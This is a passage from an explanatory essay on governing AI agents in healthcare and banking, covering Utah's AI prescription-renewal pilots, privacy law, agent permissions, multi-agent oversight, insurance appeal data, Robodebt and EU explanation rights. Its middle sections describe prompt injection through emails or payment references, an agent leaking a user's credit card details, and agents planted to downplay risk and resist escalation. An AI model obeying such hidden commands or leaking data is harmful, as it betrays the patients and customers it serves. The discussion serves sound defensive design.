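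Prescription renewal is the best-documented of the three tasks, because Utah set aside some of its rules to test it. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, and the service opened in January 2026.

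The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step of a prescription renewal by the AI system. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and reads the dose, then checks Surescripts, a prescription data network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over. Otherwise the system asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

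Doctronic may not start a treatment, change a dose, or refill controlled substances or injections. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of permitted drugs at 191. They include vitamin D, antidepressants, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If Doctronic wrongly refuses to refill a blood thinner, the patient may run out and have a stroke, and if it wrongly approves a refill for a patient who has started bleeding internally, the patient may die.

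Utah has since approved similar pilots by other companies. Legion Health also renews existing prescriptions, under terms summarised by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026, including to patients who had never had them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives later changes to the terms.

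| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random monthly samples | At least 10% a month |
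| Agreement with physicians required to advance | The original contract names the measure but no figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

One of the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 doubted that anyone would ever want an agent to diagnose a patient and then prescribe a medicine. Within a year, Nolla's app was doing this, though only for a condition where the likely side effects of treatment are redness and dryness.

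### What the first results measure

Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The pilot's figures are more relevant, because that study tested the treatment of new complaints, not the decision to continue a drug the patient already takes. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to check agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

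A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the AI, because second physicians didn't recheck renewals the first had accepted and so could only raise the agreement rate. Doctronic would have missed the 98% that Utah requires of Legion with or without the second review, although the two companies may count requests for more information differently.

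At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and the first physician would hold back about 65 of them. In the phase when physicians check renewals only after they are issued, those patients may already have up to 90 days of tablets. The contract's terms for that phase set no deadline for the check.

The AI referred the remaining 280 requests to a physician, and physicians considered about 87 of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The same adjustment could also let through some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed needed human review. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

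Doctronic's own physicians did the checking, using information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician might also approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board. That is encouraging, but two clinicians reading the same incomplete history can also agree and be wrong. An outside evaluation has begun, according to the slides.

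After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them later.

### The medical board's objection, and who is liable

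In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, with 11 of its 14 members signing the request. The board had not been consulted and feared that patients who renew drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That review addresses the board's fear only until the first phase ends. The contract's limit on renewals without a clinician visit addresses it better, though the main text leaves the number to be set for each drug. The state later removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches) from the list.

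Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. Under the contract, however, the state's licensing division will not take action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep the right to sue, so an injured patient could win compensation even if the state disciplined nobody. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for the system. Utah now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

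### How much the agent should read

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to read a patient's health record before renewing a drug. Reading the record could prevent the kidney mistake, but it would also expose more of the patient's history to a company she may have contacted only for a refill.

US law deals with this conflict through the "minimum necessary" rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only the patient information a task requires. They must identify which staff need which kinds of information, and they may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless they can justify needing all of it. The rule does not limit what one doctor sends another for treatment, but it does apply when a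 clinic sends records to an insurer for prior authorization.

The rule would let an agent see recent kidney tests before it renews a blood thinner, but the agent probably wouldn't need a psychiatrist's letter from 2015. An agent with access to the whole record may open that letter while looking for the tests. The hospital can prevent this by giving the agent a search tool that returns only the latest kidney result. The tool takes more work to set up than general access, and the agent may then miss a warning in a document nobody expected it to need.

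HIPAA also binds outside vendors that handle patient data for a hospital or insurer. A vendor must protect the data, report breaches, sign a contract that restricts its use of the data, and hold its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. A clinic may buy an agent from one firm that runs it on a second firm's language model and stores its logs with a third. Each firm needs a contract, and each may hold a copy of whatever the agent read. Utah's contract also bans selling Doctronic users' data or using it for advertising, even with the names removed.

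Banks are under a stricter confidentiality rule. They may not disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR), or any information that would show that one exists, to the customer or anyone else except the authorities and a few other permitted recipients. Unlawful disclosure can lead to a prison sentence. The rule does not cover the underlying bank statements.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chat agent why his transfer is late, and the agent finds a note about a suspicious activity report (SAR) in his file. Telling him about the report is illegal. If the agent says it can't discuss compliance reports on his account, he can guess that one exists, unless every customer gets the same reply. It is safest to give agents that talk to customers no access to such notes, because an agent can't reveal or hint at something it has never read.

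### Strangers' text and outgoing channels

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in text the agent reads, such as an email, a faxed record or the reference line of a payment, and the agent may carry it out. Language models are less reliable than a careful employee at telling a fraudulent message from a manager's instruction. A launderer could write in a payment reference that the bank has already cleared the transfer. If the agent can send email, a hidden command could make it forward a patient's file.

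*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agents' permissions and treats prompt injection mainly as a problem of authority. A stranger who has no right to a file can hide instructions in text that the agent reads, and so use the agent's right to the file. Checking the agent's password doesn't prevent this, because the agent is using its own valid access.

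Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a test of web agents in which one agent leaked a user's credit card details during a task, while another declined to answer. The benchmark gave both a score of zero, so a bank comparing agents by score would not have noticed the difference. The test did not measure how often agents leak data in hospitals or banks.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Surapani and colleagues argue that software outside the agent should check each action at the moment the agent attempts it. The check should establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and on which record. A single broad permission at the start of the day doesn't do this. For the tasks discussed here, a cautious set of permissions might look like this:

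| Task | The agent can read | It can do alone | It needs separate permission to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | The conversation and the current lists of drugs and allergies | Save a draft | Change the permanent record |
| Patient message | The message and main diagnoses | Move the message forward | Close it or give medical advice |
| Renewal | Prescription history, relevant tests and the patient's answers | Prepare the renewal | Send it to the pharmacy |
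| Bank alert | Transactions and the customer's profile | Gather evidence and draft a summary | Close the alert or file a SAR |

An agent with read-only access can still leak the records it reads, so the hospital also has to close or restrict outgoing channels. These include web search, since a query can contain a patient's name and diagnosis. An agent allowed to open any one patient's file could also open 10,000 in a day without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such accumulation one of the main unsolved problems. A daily cap close to the number of files a human clerk would need is crude but easy to enforce.

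Having an agent write drafts keeps its errors out of the record until a person signs, though tired clinicians may approve drafts without reading them. The system must also prevent other programs from treating a draft as fact. Otherwise, a penicillin allergy drafted by mistake could reach a prior authorization request before the doctor deletes it.

An agent needs separate, specific permission for each act that can't be undone, such as sending a record to an outside address. A physician can check an order for 30 tablets of a named drug for one patient at one pharmacy before she approves it, but if she approves "pharmacy tasks" for the afternoon, she can't check what the agent will do.

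People also need to be able to stop an agent midway without leaving the patient worse off. Suppose an agent is moving a prescription to another pharmacy. If it cancels the old prescription first and someone stops it there, the patient has none. The agent should send the new one first, or the software should restore the old one automatically if the transfer fails. People should be able to stop the agent by cutting off its access, since an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

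Logs let people find out afterwards what happened. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to record every decision point. A useful log shows which files the agent opened, what it sent and who approved it. The log should come from the systems the agent used, because an explanation the agent writes afterwards may leave something out. But a log that copies every page the agent read becomes a second medical record, or a second file of secret SARs, so it should point to the documents where possible and have its own access limits.

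### Agents that check other agents

People can't check every step, so developers also use AI to supervise AI. Doctronic has a language model review all patient interactions. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests a more elaborate arrangement based on how nurses refer cases to physicians and physicians to specialists. One agent chooses the roles that a case needs, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each medical agent rates the risk from low to critical, states its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can reject the escalation and send the case back. A final agent weighs all the opinions.

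The system can also bring in a clinician, and it often did so when its agents were very confident but rated the risk as high. That is sensible, because a confident agent can still be wrong, and a mistake about a blood thinner can do far more harm than one about vitamin D.

Kim and colleagues report that their system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. The gains were mostly modest. When the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.6% of its responses to hostile medical prompts were appropriate, compared with 60.6% for the next best method, in which models debate each other. The margins of error overlap, and more than a third of the system's responses were still inappropriate. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%.

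Removing the first tier reduced safety the most. Using the strongest models there and weaker ones above was about as safe as using the strongest everywhere, so a hospital that wants to save money may do better to use cheaper models in the higher tiers than for initial screening. The researchers also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the share of these agents grew, but it stayed higher than in two rival systems.

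That experiment mixed bad agents with good ones, so it doesn't show what happens when every agent is wrong for the same reason. This is more likely when they all run on one model, as they did in the Gemini comparison. Changing a model's assigned role from nurse to cardiologist doesn't give it new facts. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous proposals, and half of each checker's misses come from a gap they all share. About one dangerous proposal in 20 would get past all three, compared with one in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. Language models also scored the answers on two of the benchmarks, so the scores could contain such shared errors too.

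Extra agents can add mistakes. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems built from agents that rarely invented facts on their own. When combined, the agents invented facts at rates approaching 14%, because errors in early steps led later agents to do so.

Checking against separate evidence is more useful than having the same model review the case again. When Doctronic's system compares a photograph of the pill bottle with the Surescripts record, it can find a changed dose that agents would miss from the photograph alone, no matter how many reviewed it. Clinicians should also examine a random sample of the cases that every agent passed, because if they see only the cases the agents flag, they will never see the errors that all the agents share.

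## Reasons, notice and appeal

When an agent and the programs that check it all miss the same mistake, the patient may be the first person able to notice it. She can appeal only if she knows a decision was made. She will know if she receives a letter refusing twelve sessions of physiotherapy, but she gets no letter when an agent leaves her message in a slow queue. Nor does anyone appeal when software dismisses a bank alert.

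She also needs to know how the insurer decided and its specific reason. If the insurer writes only that the treatment isn't medically necessary, her doctor has to guess what to send, but if it explains that the file contains no recent walking test, a therapist can do one the next day. The appeal has to be cheap and simple enough for a sick person to attempt. Her health or savings also need protection while she waits, because a patient who wins after three months may already have paid for the treatment or missed the period when it would have helped.

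### What overturn rates prove

Appeal outcomes are also the main public evidence of how often insurers wrongly refuse care, but they are easy to misread. The complaint in the class action over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will need care, alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts have claimed that UnitedHealth uses an AI with a 90% error rate, a figure that HEALTH CARE un-covered traces to this lawsuit.

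Out of 10,000 denials, then, patients appealed 20, winning 18 and losing two. Nobody appealed the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if those denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

The table repeats this calculation for other groups of denials. The figures for 2023, 2024 and Original Medicare come from KFF, those for 2023 as summarised by the American Hospital Association (2025). The nursing facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). One insurer, Select Health, published its own figures for non-urgent requests in *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* and *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*.

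| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly | Reversed, as a share of all denials | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict complaint (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 88.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 88.5% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |
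| Original Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 93.6% |
| Select Health, Medicare, 2025 | 6.2% | 97% | 6.0% | 93.8% |
| Select Health, Medicaid, 2025 | 56% | 45% | 25% | 44% |

Patients and doctors appealed more than half of Select Health's Medicaid denials and got a quarter of all Medicaid denials reversed, about four times the Medicare share. Yet the overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, was much higher for Medicare. The two programmes serve different people, so this comparison doesn't prove that either programme's denials were worse, but it does show that a plan can have a low overturn rate and still have many denials reversed.

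The inspector general's figures also cast doubt on the complaint's 0.2% appeal rate, since they show patients appealing nursing facility refusals 90 times as often. The two rates may not be comparable, because the inspector general counted refusals of admission and the lawsuit is mainly about coverage that ended during a stay.

Doctors probably appeal the denials they expect to win, so unappealed denials should be wrong less often, though how much less is unclear. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If doctors had already appealed all the strong cases in 2019, appealing a larger share should have lowered the overturn rate. This suggests that many winnable denials still go unchallenged, though the mix of denials may also have changed.

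Some appeals succeed because they include documents missing from the original request, though the insurer could have asked for them before refusing. The insurer could easily record whether each successful appeal included new evidence, which would distinguish refusals caused by poor judgment from those caused by missing documents.

Paperwork doesn't fully explain the reversals for nursing facilities. Insurers overturned 97% of the appealed refusals issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At those rates, appeals almost always succeed, so a refused patient's care depends on whether she appeals. The inspector general concluded that insurers had at first refused some patients necessary care. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected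 that the findings ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of this care, Connole reported. Those variations may justify checking requests closely, but they don't explain why insurers reversed almost every refusal that someone appealed.

The figures for other kinds of post-acute care are very different. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. A low reversal rate can mean that the denials were sound, or that the insurer's second reviewer repeated the first one's mistake. Insurers must now publish overall approval, denial and appeal rates, but KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) found that the figures can be hard even to locate on insurers' websites. CMS is piloting data collection by type of service and expects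 to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

Better appeal data would still leave out the people who never appealed. To cover them, independent clinicians could review a random sample of unappealed denials. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used only data matching and division, not AI. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

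Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, it calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total. She owes nothing, because Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had pointed out this problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

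A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated what followed. Its overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times (2023), describes how the burden of proof moved to recipients. Officers used to examine about 20,000 mismatches a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before claiming a debt. Robodebt's first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

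Many people never had a fair chance to respond. Notices went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Some people logged on and confirmed their correct annual earnings without any warning that the software would average them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department could deduct the money from current benefits, take tax refunds, send debt collectors and add a 10% penalty.

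Some recipients won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied in each of those cases but kept averaging other people's incomes, so the scheme would have continued even if every appeal had succeeded. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and the department kept them from becoming public by not appealing against them, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

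Officials argued that averaging was a last resort for people who had been given a chance to supply better information. Failing to reply may be a good reason to investigate someone, but it isn't evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight. In 2019 the Solicitor-General reached much the same conclusion, and the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government has refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and written off debts of $1.751 billion.

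The old reviews had used the same tax data. Automation removed the officer who looked into a mismatch before it became a debt, which also removed the practical limit on how many people the department could pursue. In its *Report* (2023), the commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, and give people a clear path to seek review. It also recommended opening the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts, who could have spotted the averaging without seeing anyone's payslips.

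### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

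The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the company used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the company tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

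A health insurer could tell a patient that it would have approved twelve sessions if her file had shown that she couldn't climb stairs. Her doctor would then know to check whether she can and, if she can't, to send evidence of that. But such a statement can be true and still conceal a bad rule. The Australian department could have told the student that she would have owed nothing if she had earned less than $3,900 that year. She would also have needed to know about the averaging, which is why the court's demand for the procedure matters.

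This right covers only fully automated decisions, which since the *SCHUFA* ruling can include a credit score. If a physician signs each refusal, even after only a brief look at the file, the insurer could argue that the right doesn't apply.

The right can also be slow to enforce, and few people would pursue a case over a phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court ruled for her in October 2019, but the company gave her no further information and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. More than five years later, the EU court was still deciding what the company had to tell her, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

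### The trade-secret objection

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. A company that has spent years developing a scoring method has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors, and checking one person's score can require other people's data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK could tell whether the company's explanation was true only if she had the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

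The EU court ruled that the company must show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Having a regulator or judge decide is a sensible compromise, although the person has to trust a review she can't see, and the regulator needs someone who understands the model.

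The objection is weaker in health insurance. A valid refusal applies a coverage criterion to a fact about the patient. Medicare Advantage insurers may not use unpublished criteria, and the fact comes from the patient's own record, so an insurer can give a complete reason without revealing how its software works. If it can't explain a refusal without revealing that, the refusal probably rests on something other than the criteria.

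Insurers have a better case for hiding the exact thresholds for automatic approval, because a clinic that knows them can write its requests to meet them. A patient challenging a refusal needs to know which criterion the reviewer thought she failed and on what evidence, but she doesn't need the thresholds.

### Specific reasons in American denials

Since 1 January 2026, US Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal marketplace plans have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization, according to slides from CMS. The American Society of Hematology notes that the requirement excludes drugs, Original Medicare and commercial insurers, so many people insured through an employer do not benefit from it.

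According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization* (2024), CMS declined to define "specific reason" but gave examples, such as the plan provisions behind the denial or a citation to the coverage criteria. An insurer might comply by citing a long policy without identifying the criterion the patient did not meet. A useful denial letter would name that criterion, the fact that counted against the patient, where in the record the reviewer found it, and what evidence would change the result.

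Generative software makes such letters easy to write, but a model can also compose a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. To prevent this, the insurer should have the reviewer record her reason first and use the software only to put it into plain language. Specific reasons still make some errors visible. When a WISeR refusal wrongly cited numbness, the radiologist could spot the mistake only because the letter named the symptom.

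An insurer can give a specific reason for a denial without mentioning that software summarised the file. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients, according to Mello and colleagues. A doctor who knew about the summary could check whether it left out something important when appealing.

### Care and money during an appeal

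HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the families named in the nH Predict lawsuit paid around $220,000 for care themselves. A court can order an insurer to repay such a bill. A family that can't afford the care takes the patient home, and if it wins later, it has no bill to be refunded. Repayment therefore mostly protects people who could afford to pay for the care themselves.

An insurer could instead keep paying until it decides the appeal. If a day in a nursing facility costs $500 and an appeal takes three days, each appeal would cost the insurer $1,500, and some patients with weak cases would appeal just for the extra days. But the insurer can reduce this cost by deciding faster, whereas under the usual arrangement the patient pays for the insurer's delays. Continued payment doesn't work for an operation that hasn't happened yet, because the insurer can't undo the operation after rejecting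 the appeal, so the only real protection is a quick decision.

Protecting money is easier, because a government that waits a few months to collect a disputed debt loses very little if the debt turns out to be real. The Robodebt commission recommended that the welfare agency neither start nor continue recovering a debt while it is disputed, unless a law expressly allows it.

### Appeals written by AI

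Doctors and patients have begun to use AI to write appeals. The software can pull the relevant facts from a medical record, draft the letter, and predict which denials the insurer is likely to reverse. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), a summary of research by Mello and colleagues, argues that this could make appealing easier and discourage wrongful denials. Confusing explanations put people off appealing, and AI could also make insurers' letters easier to understand.

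More appeals could considerably weaken insurers' incentive to deny care wrongly. At the 2024 rates for Medicare Advantage, about 91 of every 100 denials stand, mostly because nobody appeals them. If doctors appealed half of all denials and won as often as they do now, only about 60 would stand. The overturn rate would probably fall as doctors appealed weaker cases, but wrongful denials would still save insurers less than they do today.

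Mello and colleagues also warn of an AI arms race. Suppose one insurer reverses 90% of the denials that are appealed, while another reverses 30% because its appeal reviewer rarely reads the record. A tool that learns from past results will recommend that a busy clinic appeal the first insurer's denials and give up on the second's. The second insurer then faces fewer appeals, so it benefits from refusing to correct its mistakes.

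More appeals could also lead insurers to automate their replies. If doctors had appealed half of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, insurers would have received about two million appeals instead of roughly 470,000. Some states already use generative AI tools to help answer appeals. If one model writes the letter and another summarises it, perhaps nobody will look at the patient's record. A model may also write that physiotherapy failed when the patient never had any. Such mistakes give insurers good reason to demand more proof from everyone, including patients whose doctors write their own letters.

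Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. As Mello complains, insurers have not released the data that would show whether AI improves or worsens their decisions. But nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged, and the work of writing an appeal is one of the main reasons, so AI-written appeals will probably help patients at first. They will help less when evidence is missing, since a language model could have explained the averaging error to a Robodebt victim but couldn't have found her old payslips.

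A good tool for drafting appeal letters would cite the page in the record that supports each statement, and a doctor would check those pages before sending the letter. The insurer would have a clinician check the same pages before rejecting the appeal. A hospital could test whether the tool works by offering it to a random half of patients with denials, then comparing the two groups on how many got their care, how long it took and how many letters contained unsupported claims.

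Even an excellent letter usually leads to the correction of only one decision, as in the Australian tribunal cases. When an appeal exposes a fault in the software, the insurer should look for the same fault in the denials nobody appealed. If 30 reversals all involve a summary that skipped scanned laboratory results, the insurer can review every other denial where the patient's file contains scanned results, without waiting for those patients to complain.

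## Deciding which cases need a person

Most patients never appeal, and the rest can do so only after a decision has gone against them. An insurer therefore has to choose in advance which of an agent's proposals a person will review before they take effect. That choice sets the decision boundary, and it depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, whether a correction can undo that harm, how likely someone is to notice the error, whether the person affected can appeal, how often the agent is wrong, and how serious a delay would be.

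### What a review is worth

A short calculation combines these factors. Let p be the probability that the agent's proposal is wrong, H the harm a wrong decision does, r the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. On average a review prevents p × r × H of harm, so it pays when

p × r × H > c

H depends on how severe the harm is, how far it can be reversed, and how often people detect and appeal the mistake. Suppose a wrongful refusal of rehabilitation does $25,000 of harm if nobody corrects it. If patients get 40% of such refusals reversed, and a reversal undoes half the harm, the average harm is $25,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or $20,000. A refund undoes nearly all the harm of a mistaken bill. Hardly anyone discovers that a bank alert was wrongly closed, so almost none of that harm is undone.

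Suppose also that the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, and that a review costs $50 in staff time and an average of $10 in delay to the patient. Without review, the expected harm is $400 per case. The $60 review is worthwhile if the reviewer corrects more than 60/400, or 15%, of the errors. A reviewer who corrects 65% of them prevents an average of $260 of harm per case. Delay matters most when the agent proposes to approve something urgent. If the wait would cost the patient $500, a review can be worthwhile only if the expected harm from a wrong approval exceeds $500.

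The test doesn't need an exact price for a lost recovery, though many people will object to setting any price. With these figures and a 65% catch rate, review is worth its cost whenever H is above about $4,600. A committee that can't agree whether to value the harm of a wrongful refusal at $15,000 or $50,000 can probably agree that it exceeds $4,600. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends money estimates only where evidence supports them, and ranked severity classes elsewhere.

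The insurer has to measure the error rate on its own cases, since published tests give only a rough idea of it. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, ran Anthropic's Opus 5 model in a simulated healthcare office with 87 software tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Even with a checklist for each task, the agent completed only 72% of the clinic's prior authorization tasks and 36% of the insurer's review tasks. It attempted 25 tasks of each kind once each, so the true completion rate for the insurer's tasks could plausibly be between 20% and 55%. The agent failed a task if it missed any required check, so some failures may have been clerical. Still, an insurer should not assume that an agent with a 2% error rate on one narrow step will have the same error rate on a whole case.

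The test also treats each case as separate, so it underestimates the harm from an agent whose mistakes feed into its later work. Darapaneni and colleagues add a term for this. In their example, an unreviewed action does harm worth a third of the cost of a review, so the simple test would never call for one. When errors can spread through later unreviewed actions, the total cost is lowest if people review about a fifth of all actions. An insurer would gain most by reviewing steps that many others depend on, such as extracting the diagnosis from the record.

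### When the reviewer catches too little

If the reviewer corrects only 5% of the errors, the review prevents $20 of harm and costs $60, so it fails the test. But the expected harm per case is $400 if the agent decides alone and $380 with the review. The test compares only these two options, and both can be bad, so the insurer should also consider a better review or having a person decide from the start.

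| Arrangement | Staff time and delay | Expected harm left | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Agent with a review that corrects 5% of errors | $60 | $380 | $440 |
| Agent with a review that corrects 65% | $60 | $140 | $200 |
| Person decides from the start, wrong in 1% of cases | $150 | $200 | $350 |

With these figures, an insurer that can't improve its review should not automate the decision. Even if a good review took twice as long, at $120, it would still be cheaper than the alternatives. But if people working alone were wrong in 2% of cases, their total would be $550, and the agent alone would cost less. An insurer therefore has to measure its staff's errors as well as the agent's.

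Employers can estimate r by planting known errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias varies by task, interface and accountability, so the result may not apply to another team. Employers can also make a cruder check by comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 65% of the errors has about a 1 in 700 chance of confirming 500 proposals in a row.

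The catch rate also falls when reviewers get too many files. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Suppose a nurse has 400 minutes a day, and she catches 65% of errors when she reads 20 files for 20 minutes each but only 15% when she reads 80 files for five minutes each. At a 2% error rate, she corrects about one error every four days with either workload.

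### Correct decisions that reviewers spoil

Reviewers sometimes change decisions that were right. An agent that is right 98% of the time gives them 49 correct decisions to spoil for every wrong one they could fix. If s is the share of correct decisions they spoil, and a spoiled decision does as much harm as an uncorrected error, review pays when

p × r × H − (1 − p) × s × H > c

A reviewer who corrects 65% of errors but makes 1% of correct decisions wrong prevents $260 of harm per case and causes $196. After subtracting the $60 cost of the review, the net gain is $4 per case. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers wrongly change a correct result, since an employer that counts only the errors reviewers catch would miss this harm.

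In prior authorization, wrongly refusing a request usually does more harm than wrongly approving one, which is a good reason to have reviewers check proposed refusals and not routine approvals.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that referral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases it refers. If an agent is right 98% of the time overall, a nurse who is right 90% of the time would make the results worse by deciding every case from scratch. She would improve them on a group of hard cases where the agent is right only 70% of the time.

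### Why an agent's own confidence is a poor boundary

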